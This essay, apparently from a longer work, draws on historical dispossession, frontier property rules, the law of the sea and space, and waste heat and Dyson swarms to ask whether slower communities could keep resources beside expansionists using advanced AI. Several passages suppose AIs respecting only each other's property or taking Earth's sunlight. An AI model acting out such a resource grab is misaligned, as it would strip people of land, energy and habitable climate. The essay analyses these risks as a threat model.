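Tribal land fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. That is an average loss of 2.2% a year, close to the rate at which new share issues diluted American shareholders in the twentieth century. Roughly two-thirds of the lost land was surplus. Most of the rest was family plots that owners sold or lost, often because they couldn't pay the taxes that came with full ownership.

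The family plots matter most for a community that wants to wait, because nobody had to break the law to get them. A community might start with 100 families that own one plot each. If debt, illness or quarrels put 3% of the remaining plots on sale every year, and outsiders buy them and never sell them back, the community has 24 plots left after 47 years. It could prevent this by forbidding sales to outsiders, but its members would then find it harder to borrow against their land.

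*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, *Science*, 2021) adds up the land that tribes have lost across the contiguous United States. The loss is 98.9% if overlapping territories count once for each tribe, and 93.9% if each area counts only once. About 42% of the tribes in the historical records have no recognised land today. The rest hold an average of 2.6% of their former area.

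These figures are approximate. Farrell and colleagues counted a whole county as a tribe's land if the tribe had territory anywhere in it, which could exaggerate the loss. On the other hand, the records probably omit some territory. Even if these errors were large, most of the estimated loss would remain. The government moved tribes an average of 239 km, generally to hotter and drier places that are less likely to have oil or gas beneath them.

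Native Americans lost holdings and comfort, not only a share in a growing economy. Carlos and colleagues note that Native Americans once had some of the highest living standards in the world and now have some of the lowest incomes and life expectancies in the United States.

### Tasmania, India and New Zealand

The Aboriginal people of Tasmania fared worst. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years before British settlers arrived in 1803. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi calls their dispossession the most plausible example he knows of total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. The settlers wanted pasture for sheep, the Tasmanians had very simple technology, and he says the Tasmanians had no authorities the settlers could negotiate with.

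That last point is doubtful, because the two sides could talk. George Augustus Robinson, a government agent, persuaded most of the Aboriginal Tasmanians who had survived years of killing to move to Flinders Island, with promises that the government didn't keep. By then they had nothing to bargain with. Only about 200 people, from a population of several thousand, reached the island, and most of them soon died there. Descendants of the Aboriginal Tasmanians have recovered a few small areas of land since 1995.

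India's princes did far better under British rule. Britain sent few settlers to India and mainly wanted revenue, trade and soldiers, which local rulers could help supply. It annexed several states between 1848 and 1856, often because a ruler had died without a natural heir. After the rebellion of 1857, which many princes helped suppress, Queen Victoria promised to respect their rights, and annexation almost stopped. More than 500 princes still ruled about two-fifths of India's territory when Britain left in 1947.

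Assadi gave Filan similar examples from other conquests, in which the conquerors spared people whose work or authority they needed. The Spanish made the Aztec royal family nobles because people already obeyed them. In China, by one account, the Mongols planned to kill the inhabitants and use the land as pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, suggested taxing them instead.

The princes became dispensable after independence. Nearly all of them joined India or Pakistan within two years, and the Indian army took Hyderabad, one of the largest states, in September 1948. India's constitution promised the former rulers tax-free yearly payments. In 1970 the Supreme Court overturned the government's attempt to stop recognising them as rulers. Parliament amended the constitution the following year to abolish the payments.

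This is the tactic that Assadi says other Americans would never use against Alaska. The few hundred former rulers were easy to single out, and few voters could imagine becoming one. The princes lost their power and a guaranteed income, but many stayed comfortable because they kept palaces and private fortunes.

In the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, the British Crown promised New Zealand's Māori possession of their lands for as long as they wished to keep them. More than 500 chiefs eventually signed the treaty. Māori owned nearly the whole country at the time. Over the next quarter of a century, the Crown bought most of the South Island cheaply. After wars in the 1860s, the colonial government confiscated more than 3 million acres in the North Island. From 1865, a special court also turned shared Māori title into individual interests that buyers could acquire one at a time, much as the Dawes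 Act later did. In 1877 a judge dismissed the treaty as "a simple nullity". Māori freehold land is now about 5% of the country.

Unlike most broken promises, this one eventually led to some compensation. In 1975 Parliament set up a tribunal to hear complaints under the treaty, and ten years later it allowed claims going back to 1840. Two large tribes, Waikato-Tainui and Ngāi Tahu, settled in the 1990s for NZ$170 million each. That was a small fraction of what they had lost, but Ngāi Tahu has since grown its settlement into assets worth more than NZ$1.5 billion. Both settlements also guarantee the tribe a fixed percentage of any further payments once the government's total spending on such settlements passes a set amount. Weaker parties rarely secure a share like this in addition to a fixed sum.

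Although Māori were citizens with seats in Parliament, they protested for generations before most other New Zealanders agreed that the government owed them something. A patient actor can't count on a stronger rival regretting what it did, and even if the rival does, payment may come more than a century late.

### Small states and the norm against conquest

Defenders of property rights can fairly point to small states that have survived even though they could not defend themselves against their neighbours. San Marino has about 34,000 people and is surrounded by Italy, which has about 59 million. Liechtenstein has remained independent since abolishing its army in 1868.

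Anyone who judges the safety of small states only by those that still exist will be far too optimistic. The Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 largely self-governing territories in the late eighteenth century, and the German Confederation that replaced it after Napoleon had only 39 members. San Marino outlived the other small Italian states because those who unified Italy chose not to annex it.

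The period since 1945 is better evidence, because conquest became rarer for states in general. Zacher found in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001) that attempts to change borders by force had declined markedly. Before 1945, about 80% of wars over territory ended with some of it changing hands, compared with about 30% since then. Fazal studied two centuries of invasion and occupation in *State Death* and concluded that an international norm against conquest had largely prevented the violent takeover of states since 1945. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a US-led coalition drove it out within seven months.

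Fazal credits the United States with imposing this norm, and warns that conquest could become common again if American power or preferences change. *The Return of Conquest? (2022)* also points out that the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq overthrew governments but left the borders alone. So even if the norm holds, a patient state could keep all its territory and still lose control of it.

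Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, used more complete data and found that attempts to seize parts of countries had remained far more common than earlier researchers thought. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then occupied a large area. Now it more often seizes a small area and tries to avoid a war. Altman concludes that the danger of war restrains states, and finds little evidence that a norm protecting borders explains the decline.

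His data suggest that attackers increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison, because seizing them is less likely to start a war. A patient actor might well have idle, undefended land of this kind on a frontier. Small losses also add up, and an owner that gives up 1% of its remaining land each year has about 37% left after a century.

Owners can't assume that worthless land is safe, either. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the value of the territory mostly fails to explain seizures since 1945. States often take land to be seen taking it, and ambitious officers may push for it to advance their careers. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) announces a book extending this work to 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, and adds that many of the wars since 1945 happened because attackers misjudged what they could get away with.

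Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 to try to take the whole country. It had promised to respect Ukraine's borders in 1994, when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory. By late 2025 Russia held about a fifth of the country, and *A Call to Action* (Nagl, 2026) still described the war as ongoing in August 2026. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) argued that other powers would be more tempted to try conquest if Russia kept what it had taken, especially if other countries recognised the transfer. The US is not a reliable defender of the norm against conquest either. In January 2025, shortly before returning as president, Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to gain control of Greenland.

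Ukraine's survival shows that weaker owners can inflict heavy losses on an invader when strong countries arm them. But Ukraine has still lost control of territory to which it holds legal title. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, notes that other states now often refuse to recognise what an attacker gains by force. This refusal can matter eventually. The US never recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and all three recovered their independence in 1991. However, they recovered it because the Soviet Union collapsed, and weaker owners can't count on that happening to a rival that is growing faster than they are.

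### What separated the outcomes

| Weaker owners | Legal protection | Usefulness to the stronger side | Outside protector | Demand for their land | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee, to 1838 | Treaties and courts, no vote | Low | None by then | Very high | Almost none of the homeland |
| Native communities in Michigan, to 1850 | Treaties, some ordinary deeds | Low | None | Lower | Small areas |
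| Tasmanians | None | Low | None | High | Nothing |
| Indian princes under Britain | Treaties | High | None | Low, since few settlers came | Most of their states after 1858 |
| Indian princes after 1947 | Constitution and courts | Low | None | High, for political control | Private wealth |
| Māori | Treaty, later votes | Moderate at first | None | High | About 5% of the land, some compensation |
| Kuwait, 1990 | International law | High, as an oil exporter | US-led coalition | High | Everything |

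A handful of cases can't show how much each factor mattered, especially as several of the factors tend to occur together. But the cases suggest that legal protection alone was not enough, since the Cherokee, the Māori and the princes all had it in writing.

Strong owners can also reserve a legal order for themselves. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, describes how European powers in the nineteenth century limited conquest among themselves while they dominated people elsewhere. This supports Lermen's suspicion that AIs could respect one another's property and not ours. Assadi answers that the Tasmanians and the British had never shared a property system, whereas humans and AIs will have shared one for a long time before the gap in ability becomes that large. He is right that this makes Tasmania a poor guide to the early years. The Cherokee are a better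 guide because they had dealt with American law for decades. If patient owners hold the same shares and deeds as everyone else, a government would find it harder to separate them from other owners than it was to separate treaty land from farms. But a law against "idle" owners would be no harder to write than the laws Georgia passed.

Of the things that protected weaker owners in the past, usefulness to the conqueror is the least likely to protect them from an expansionist with advanced AI. Britain needed local princes, and the Mongols needed Chinese farmers, because a conqueror could not produce administrators and workers at will. An expansionist with advanced AI could run more copies of its systems instead, so it would have little use for the people on the land, however skilled they were by human standards.

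An outside protector is more promising, because the owner doesn't have to be strong itself. A patient community with no AI could be safe beside one AI-run state if another equally strong one would fight to defend it. Native nations had something like this while France and Britain competed for North America, and Carlos and colleagues note that the nations' position worsened once France withdrew in 1763. But Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most likely to disappear, as Poland did when its neighbours divided it up in the late eighteenth century. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first. A distant protector with no use for the owner's resources would be safer, as long as it kept caring about the outcome.

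Low demand for the land protected people in Michigan, and for a time in Acadia, on Canada's Atlantic coast. French settlers there lived peacefully beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century, partly because they farmed drained salt marshes and left the forests and hunting grounds alone. The British ended this by deporting most of the settlers, starting in 1755. An expansionist might similarly prefer asteroids or deserts to a patient community's farms.

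Growth spreads demand to places that outsiders had not wanted before. The settler population of the United States rose from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, or about 2.9% a year. By the last decades of that period, settlers wanted the land of Native nations that had seemed remote in the first. An economy growing at 30% a year would expand by the same factor in less than ten years.

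## Who gets unclaimed resources

Native nations already owned the land they lost, but most of the solar system belongs to nobody, so a patient actor has no deed, treaty or court ruling there for a rival to violate. Its eventual share depends on how unowned things become property. People have mostly let whoever came first keep what they took, divided the frontier by treaty, or set shares aside for those who weren't ready to use them. These rules would leave very different amounts for someone who arrived a century late.

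### Taking first and arguing later

Often there is no clear rule about who owns a resource when the first takers arrive. *Growth at the Resource Frontier* (Beraja and Yuchtman, 2026) examines cases in which new technology made neglected resources valuable before anyone had settled who owned them. These resources include underground oil, radio frequencies, personal data and the online text that companies use to train AI. Companies took them because they expected large profits. Other people sued or demanded regulation, and courts and regulators often confirmed what the first takers had done.

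In the early 1920s, for example, American radio stations broadcast on whatever frequencies they liked, so their signals collided. A 1927 law introduced licences, which went free to existing broadcasters and kept newcomers out. Ninety years later the government wanted some of those frequencies for mobile phones and paid the broadcasters about $10 billion to give them up. The phone companies got in only by buying out the firms that held the old licences. Beraja and Yuchtman estimate that free spectrum accounted for roughly two-thirds of broadcasters' earnings.

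The rule for oil was worse for anyone who waited. In 1889 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that oil or gas belongs to whoever brings it up, even if it has flowed from under a neighbour's land. Suppose two farms sit above a pool of 1,000 barrels, and one pumps out 5% of what remains each year while the other waits. After 50 years 77 barrels are left, and after a century only 6, even though the farm that waited still has full title to its land.

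The first to take an unclaimed resource doesn't always keep it. New York's electric companies strung wires over the streets without asking anyone, and in 1889 the city began cutting them down. Some new resources, such as the sunlight that falls on ordinary solar panels, cause no conflict because there is plenty for everyone.

Beraja and Yuchtman also give an argument in favour of grabbing. People are more willing to open up frontiers if they can keep what they take, so a rule that reserved everything for latecomers might leave a frontier closed for longer. They estimate that industries built on new resources accounted for between 8% and 61% of American economic growth since 1963, a range too wide to show much more than that frontiers matter. A patient actor also has less reason than most to mind if a frontier stays closed.

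### First come, first served in the gold fields

English and American common law gives an unowned thing to the first person to possess it. *Allocation*, a chapter in a legal casebook, points out that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as possession and even about who was first. Miners in California had to answer these questions for themselves.

*The California Gold Rush* (Umbeck, 1977) describes how miners got access to gold-bearing land that they had no legal right to. James Marshall found gold while building a sawmill in January 1848, just before Mexico ceded California to the United States. In February the American military governor abolished the Mexican mining laws without replacing them, and the miners were legally trespassers on federal land until 1866. Nearly 10,000 people came in the first year, almost all of them armed, but there was little violence because it was easier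 to move to a new stretch of river than to fight over an old one. Umbeck found no agreement from 1848 that gave anyone a plot of their own.

By the end of 1849 California had about 107,000 people, and the gold fields were getting crowded. Umbeck uses an economic model to explain why crowding is wasteful. Suppose each miner in a valley finds $20 of gold a day, minus 10 cents for every miner working there, and could earn $8 a day elsewhere. With 60 miners, each finds $14, so together they make $360 a day more than they would elsewhere. But more miners keep coming until there are 120, each finding $8, and nobody is better off than if they had stayed away. Umbeck argues that people agree on ownership once a resource is worth more than the trouble of negotiating over it and guarding it.

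The miners called meetings and marked out plots. Umbeck collected nearly 200 of their agreements, and in every one a majority vote had settled the terms. He reasoned that if miners are about equally skilled with guns, the larger group would win a fight, so a vote gives the same result with less bloodshed. He later argued in *Might Makes Rights* (Umbeck, 1997) that nobody accepts a smaller plot than he could hold by violence, so equally armed men end up with roughly equal plots.

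Latecomers could benefit if there were enough of them to outvote the existing claim holders. On one crowded river bar, men without claims outnumbered those who had them and voted to cut every claim to 40 feet. Everyone then chose a plot in order of arrival, but the plots ran out and some men got none.

Clay and Wright (2004), in *Order Without Law*, doubt that these agreements made claims secure. They argue that the codes dealt as much with the rights of claim-jumpers, who took over other people's plots, as with those of claim holders, which led to constant insecurity and litigation. In *Gold Rush Legacy*, they add that jumping became the most common way to get a claim, because the rules often favoured whoever would use it sooner. Umbeck points out that miners spent heavily on ditches and paid thousands of dollars for good claims, which suggests they expected to keep them. Both accounts could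 be true if claims were fairly safe for people who were visibly at work.

A patient miner would have lost out on either account. At Jackass Gulch, a miner forfeited his claim if he left it for five days when there was enough water to work it, unless he was ill or had another good excuse. In a volume edited by Cole and Ostrom (2012), Andrea McDowell finds similar rules in gold rushes in Australia, West Africa, South America and Southeast Asia, where miners also held small claims only as long as they worked them.

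The limit on the size of claims was better for latecomers than the duty to work them, and a frontier could have the limit without the duty. Even then, it would soon fill up. If nobody may hold more than 1% of a frontier, the first hundred claimants can take all of it. An expansionist could get around the limit by setting up a hundred companies, or by running a hundred AIs if each had the right to make a claim.

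### Lines on a map

Treaties can assign a frontier to people who have not reached it. In 1494, two years after Columbus first crossed the Atlantic, Spain and Portugal agreed at Tordesillas on a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal would have any new lands east of the line, and Spain any west of it. Neither country knew what lands it was dividing. When a Portuguese fleet landed in Brazil in 1500, the coast turned out to be on Portugal's side.

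For a while, the treaty protected a patient actor. Portugal did little with Brazil for 30 years, and Spain left it alone. But France had not signed the treaty, and its king, Francis I, reportedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from a share of the world. French traders were soon cutting Brazilian timber, and the Dutch later held the north-east of the country for 24 years. Portugal kept Brazil by sending settlers and soldiers. Spain fared worse in North America, where England, France and the Netherlands founded colonies on land the treaty had assigned to Spain.

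The two signatories also crossed the lines they had agreed. Spain colonised the Philippines, although a second treaty in 1529 had placed them on Portugal's side. Portuguese settlers moved far west of the line in Brazil, and in 1750 the two crowns agreed on a border that largely followed who held the land. A century after Tordesillas, Portugal still had its part, but the king of Spain was also king of Portugal.

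The Berlin conference of 1884–85 included more of the powers that might otherwise have ignored an agreement. Fourteen governments, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa, set rules for claiming land on the African coast. A government had to notify the others of a new claim and maintain enough authority there to protect existing rights. The conference drew few borders, but rivals soon applied the occupation requirement inland too. European states controlled about a tenth of Africa in the 1870s and about nine-tenths by 1914.

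Awarding territory by occupation disadvantaged slow claimants. Portugal had been in Angola and Mozambique for centuries, and in 1886 it published a map that claimed all the land between them. Britain wanted the same land and had agents moving into it. In January 1890, Britain sent Portugal an ultimatum, and Portugal withdrew.

The Treaty of Tordesillas did not require its parties to occupy their lands, but it left out countries strong enough to take them. The Berlin Act included most of those countries, but its rules favoured whoever moved fastest. A patient actor would need an agreement that every strong power had joined and that let owners leave their shares unoccupied. The patient actor would also need to take part in the negotiations. Both treaties treated inhabited land as available because the people living there had no say in them.

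### Shares that wait for their owners

Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which governments adopted in 1982, each coastal state may control the resources within 200 nautical miles of its shore, even if it has no fishing fleet or drilling rig. This area is called its exclusive economic zone. The state's rights to the minerals of its continental shelf don't depend on occupying the shelf or announcing a claim.

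Kiribati, a Pacific country with about 130,000 people, has an exclusive economic zone larger than India. It could never have won that much ocean in a race. It sells fishing rights to foreign fleets, and the fees provide most of its government's income. If Kiribati waits a century to look for minerals in its zone, it will still have the rights to them. Fish are a partial exception, since a state that can't catch all the fish it allows to be caught must let other states catch the surplus. But the state sets that limit and can charge for access.

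An owner with a reserved share can still give it up for too little money. In November 2026 the US awarded its first leases to explore for deep-sea minerals in federal waters. A private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*).

Countries with long coastlines or scattered islands get large zones, while the more than 40 countries without a coast get none. Rights in these zones are also no more secure than other property rights. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims to resources in the Philippines' zone, but China refused to accept the ruling.

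Claims to satellite positions depend on both filing early and using what was filed for. A satellite that circles about 36,000 km above the equator stays over the same spot on the ground, which makes it useful for communications, but only a limited number can operate there without interfering with each other. Governments file for positions and frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Later filers must avoid interfering with earlier ones, and an operator normally has seven years to start using what it has filed for. In the late 1980s Tonga, a small country with no satellites, filed for 16 positions. It eventually secured six and rented them out.

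Most developing countries were slower and feared that the good orbital positions would be gone before they could afford a satellite. In response, governments in 1988 reserved at least one position for every country in certain frequency bands, so a country that launches its first satellite in 2088 should still have one.

The orbital positions reserved for each country generally come with frequencies for serving only that country's own territory, which is seldom enough for a profitable business. Under a similar plan for broadcasting satellites, interference from later networks had badly degraded the positions of dozens of countries by 2019, when governments gave those countries priority in applying for better ones. The low orbits that Starlink uses have no reserved positions.

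### The seabed as a live test

The Law of the Sea convention makes deep-seabed minerals outside national jurisdiction the "common heritage of mankind". No state can claim them, and companies need a contract from the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which is supposed to share the benefits.

The convention protects countries that aren't ready to mine by setting aside areas they can mine later. A company from a rich country that wants to explore for nodules, the metal-rich lumps that lie on the ocean floor, must generally propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The ISA chooses one part to keep for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise, and the company gets the other. The company has no reason to make one part worse, because it might end up with that part.

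Fast companies have also gained access to the reserved half. Two firms, NORI and TOML, obtained exploration contracts in reserved areas because Nauru and Tonga sponsored them. Both belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian company. Nauru and Tonga can expect some payment, but other developing countries can't explore those areas while the contracts last.

The United States never joined the convention. A 1980 American law treats seabed mining as a freedom every country has on the high seas, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under it. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* reports an analysis of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Companies have applied for or received US rights to an area about half as large as the area ISA members have designated for mining there.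 Most of these applications came within a year and a half, whereas the ISA has been issuing exploration licences for 25 years. The American claims have therefore grown roughly eight times as fast, although many are still only applications. Some of the claims overlap with areas the ISA is holding for developing countries.

The Metals Company is pursuing both routes. It has applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for an American licence to explore and a permit to mine in international waters, and expects a decision by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Conservation groups sued in September over NOAA's certification of the exploration application. PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reports that the ISA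 has extended NORI's contract. NORI and TOML have also taken the ISA to an international tribunal. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes this as the first contentious case to reach the tribunal's seabed chamber, and the first in which judges have examined the limits of the ISA's discretion.

The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) counts more than 40 governments that oppose mining in international waters for now. Nobody has begun commercial mining there or applied to the ISA for permission, partly because the ISA hasn't finished its rules, which its council delayed again in July. The delay suits these governments, but it also gives companies a reason to seek permission from the US government instead.

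If NOAA grants the permit and buyers accept the metal, a powerful country outside the agreement will have opened the common heritage to whoever takes it first, much as France did with the Treaty of Tordesillas. If other countries refuse to buy or process the metal, the reserved areas may survive. The rule has so far protected latecomers mainly because deep-sea mining hasn't been profitable.

### What a company may take in space

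Space has a similar gap between what belongs to everyone and what a company can take. Under Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, is "not subject to national appropriation" by claims of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. All the major space powers have joined the treaty, which also makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising their companies, so a firm can't escape it just by being private.

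In 2015 Congress decided that a company doesn't appropriate an asteroid by mining it. Under the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, American citizens may own, use and sell the resources they obtain in space, while the US disclaims any sovereignty over the places they come from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the US launched with seven other countries in 2020, also state that extracting resources isn't inherently appropriation. More than 60 countries have signed them, but China and Russia have not.

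| What a company might take | Legal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ore or ice it has extracted | The company owns it under the American law and others like it, though not every government accepts this |
| The ground it came from | Nobody can own it |
| A small asteroid, mined until nothing is left | Unsettled |
| The area around a mine | The company can't own it, but under the Accords its government can announce a temporary "safety zone" and ask others to coordinate before entering |
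| Sunlight collected in orbit around the Sun | No specific rule limits the amount |

Supporters compare owning resources extracted in space to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but fishers own what they catch. It also resembles the rule for oil. A patient actor that reached the Moon in 2126 would have the same legal right to explore it as anyone else, but no claim to ice that others had already removed. Safety zones are supposed to be temporary, but a mine would need one for as long as it operated, even if that was a century.

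Sunlight may be the largest unclaimed resource, and it is the hardest to fit into the treaty. A company that puts collectors into orbit around the Sun owns the collectors and doesn't need to claim any territory. Spacecraft already gather solar power without anyone objecting, and the treaty sets no limit on the number of collectors. A company that captured a millionth of the Sun's output would have more than a thousand times the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. If its government had authorised the project, the company could argue that it had only used space, which the treaty leaves free for everyone.

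Other governments could answer that Article II forbids appropriation "by means of use", and that a swarm large enough to leave little for anyone else would be such appropriation. No court has ruled on the question. Forethought considers it unclear which private uses of space resources would break the treaty, and describes the American position as very permissive. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests working towards an international understanding of the treaty under which grabbing space resources is clearly illegal.

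That would help a patient actor only as long as governments kept to it, and any of them can leave the treaty with a year's notice. A ban on grabbing would also not settle what each government should eventually receive. The Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to go further. It declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, like those of the seabed, and called for an international system to manage them once mining became feasible. Fewer than 20 countries are parties to the agreement, and none of them is a leading space power.

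The UN's committee on outer space set up a working group on space resources in 2021. The group is due to finish drafting recommended principles in 2027, but they won't be binding. A principle that simply encouraged governments to share the benefits would do little for a patient actor, who would gain more from a divide-and-choose rule like the seabed's. Under that rule, a company that wanted to mine one asteroid would have to survey two of similar value and leave the other for latecomers. For sunlight, governments could limit how much of the Sun's output any one country's collectors may capture.

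Expansionists would have little reason to accept such rules once they had something to lose. Umbeck's theory suggests that people seldom define ownership of a resource while it looks worthless, and that bargaining over it becomes harder as its value rises. Space mining is still close to worthless, so governments have little incentive to negotiate rules, but there are few established companies to resist them.

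## Heat, shade and debris: harms that title does not stop

Rules for dividing resources determine who may use them, but don't limit how that use affects everyone else. A community could keep every acre it owns and still lose its crops because a rival's industry has overheated the air or blocked the Sun. Economists call these effects spillovers. They are a particular problem for patient actors because a rival can cause them without trespassing, breaking a contract or wanting anything the victim owns.

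### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. People use about 20 terawatts (TW), while Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight, so the extra heat hardly matters now. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. Switching to nuclear fusion would cut greenhouse gases but not waste heat. After about six more doublings of energy use, waste heat would equal 1% of absorbed sunlight.

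A planet radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. So if waste heat equals a fraction *q* of absorbed sunlight, Earth's average temperature rises from 288 kelvin (15°C) to 288 × (1 + *q*)^(1/4) kelvin. The table applies this formula to energy use that grows 2.3% a year, doubling about every 30 years, and to energy use that doubles every year.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Years away at 2.3% growth | Years away if energy use doubles yearly |
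|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7°C | 180 | 6 |
| 9% | 6°C | 275 | 9 |
| 72% | 42°C | 370 | 12 |

Balbi and Lingam chose the two higher temperatures as thresholds. Some ecological models suggest that a rapid rise of about 6°C could make biodiversity collapse worldwide. At about 42°C, Earth could start losing its water to space.

The formula assumes that the atmosphere and the ice caps stay as they are, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. With a typical estimate of these effects, the first row's warming would be nearly 2°C instead of 0.7°C. Even if more efficient technology cut the heat from each activity by 90%, it would delay every date in the table by only about a century at 2.3% growth, and by little more than three years if energy use doubled yearly.

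The source of the energy matters more. Wind and water power add almost no new heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly collect sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add at most about 30% as much heat as a reactor supplying the same energy. Power beamed down from space all ends up as new heat.

Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, argues that heat would force a very large AI economy to move into space, where it could add more radiators as it grew. But expansionists might not move in time to protect anyone else. If their machines still work in air at 50°C, they can keep building on Earth long after a neighbour's harvest has failed. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought rapid industrialisation was more likely to wreck Earth's climate than a swarm of solar collectors was to block its sunlight, and the table's last column supports that view.

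### Collectors between Earth and the Sun

Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, but an industry in space could still block much of that light, depending on where it puts its collectors. If a swarm inside Earth's orbit captures 10% of sunlight and covers every direction evenly, Earth loses about 10% of its daylight. Fewer collectors could block much more sunlight from Earth if builders put them in the plane of Earth's orbit. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a continuous band in that plane covering 1% of the surrounding sphere could block all of Earth's sunlight.

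Earth might lose much of its daylight with little warning. Drescher follows Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for building a Dyson swarm from Mercury in 31 years, and finds that daylight on Earth would hardly change for the first 27 years. It would fall by a few per cent in the next year, and most of the loss would come in the last two or three years.

She expects the surface to freeze within months and the oceans over centuries, which assumes that none of the captured energy reaches Earth. But the swarm would eventually turn that energy into heat and radiate it as infrared. If it radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy as before and might be dark but not frozen, though plants can't grow on infrared.

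Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight could therefore overheat Earth. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* pointed out that Earth would receive the swarm's infrared in addition to its normal sunlight. If that doubled the energy Earth absorbed, the formula above gives a warming of about 54°C. So the builders of a complete swarm would have to both leave a gap and direct their waste heat away from Earth.

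Collectors outside Earth's orbit don't shade Earth, but they still send heat back to it. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) concluded that life on Earth could survive a swarm of solar cells only if the swarm was outside Earth's orbit, and that people would still need some way to control the planet's temperature. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a complete swarm there would warm Earth by 140°C.

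Peters's compromise is a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would cover 22% of the sphere at that distance, according to pv magazine. It would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity, nearly a trillion times as much power as people use now, and warm Earth by less than 3°C. A patient community could therefore live beside an enormous space industry if the industry accepted limits.

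An expansionist has a strong reason to build closer to the Sun, though. Sunlight weakens with distance, so a collector at 2.13 times Earth's distance, far enough out to spare Earth, would need about 30 times the area of one at Mercury's distance to gather the same energy.

Collectors can also harm other collectors. Suppose a patient actor owns a ring of collectors that produces 100 units of power, and a rival builds a swarm nearer the Sun that blocks 60% of the ring's light. The patient actor still has all its equipment, but now produces only 40 units. Infrared from the rival's swarm may reduce output further by heating the ring's solar cells, which work less well when hot.

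Courts have disagreed about shade. In 1959 a Florida appeals court let the Fontainebleau Hotel build a 14-storey addition that would shade a neighbouring hotel's pool, because owners had no right to sunlight that crossed other people's land. In 1982 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let the owner of a solar-heated house sue over similar shading. In England, a building that has enjoyed light through its windows for 20 years can acquire a right to it. That rule would strongly support a claim to the sunlight that reaches Earth, but it would not protect a patient actor's newly built collectors.

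### Whether cheapness would protect Earth's sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answers some technology enthusiasts who argue that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system is so large. He compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 out of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but he won't unless he wants to. Similarly, an AI that wanted as much energy as possible would get slightly more by taking Earth's share too.

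Yudkowsky didn't think trade would solve this, for much the same reason Salib and Goldstein give: an AI short of energy could use it more productively than people can. He also expected at least one AI to want all the sunlight, because a company whose AI was content with a single solar panel would replace it with a more ambitious one.

He meant to dispute only the step from "the solar system is large" to "we will be safe". He added that if an AI did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, since 8 billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

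Sparing Earth would also take more of the swarm's output than his figure suggests if the builders use a single layer of collectors. Drescher proposes leaving open a permanent band along Earth's path, which would give up roughly 1 part in 25,000 of the swarm's output, but she treats the Sun as a point. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, so the light that reaches us fills a beam about 67 Earths wide at Mercury's distance. A gap wide enough for that beam also lets through a lot of light that misses Earth.

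| What the builders leave for Earth | Share of the Sun's output they give up | Share of Arnault's $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Only the light that reaches Earth | 0.000000045% | $77 |
| A gap that moves with Earth | 0.0014% | $2.3 million |
| A permanent band along Earth's path | 0.74% | $1.3 billion |

The builders could bring the cost back down by adding a second layer farther out to catch the light that misses Earth. But the design in the last row might be the cheapest for builders who didn't want to steer millions of collectors out of the way.

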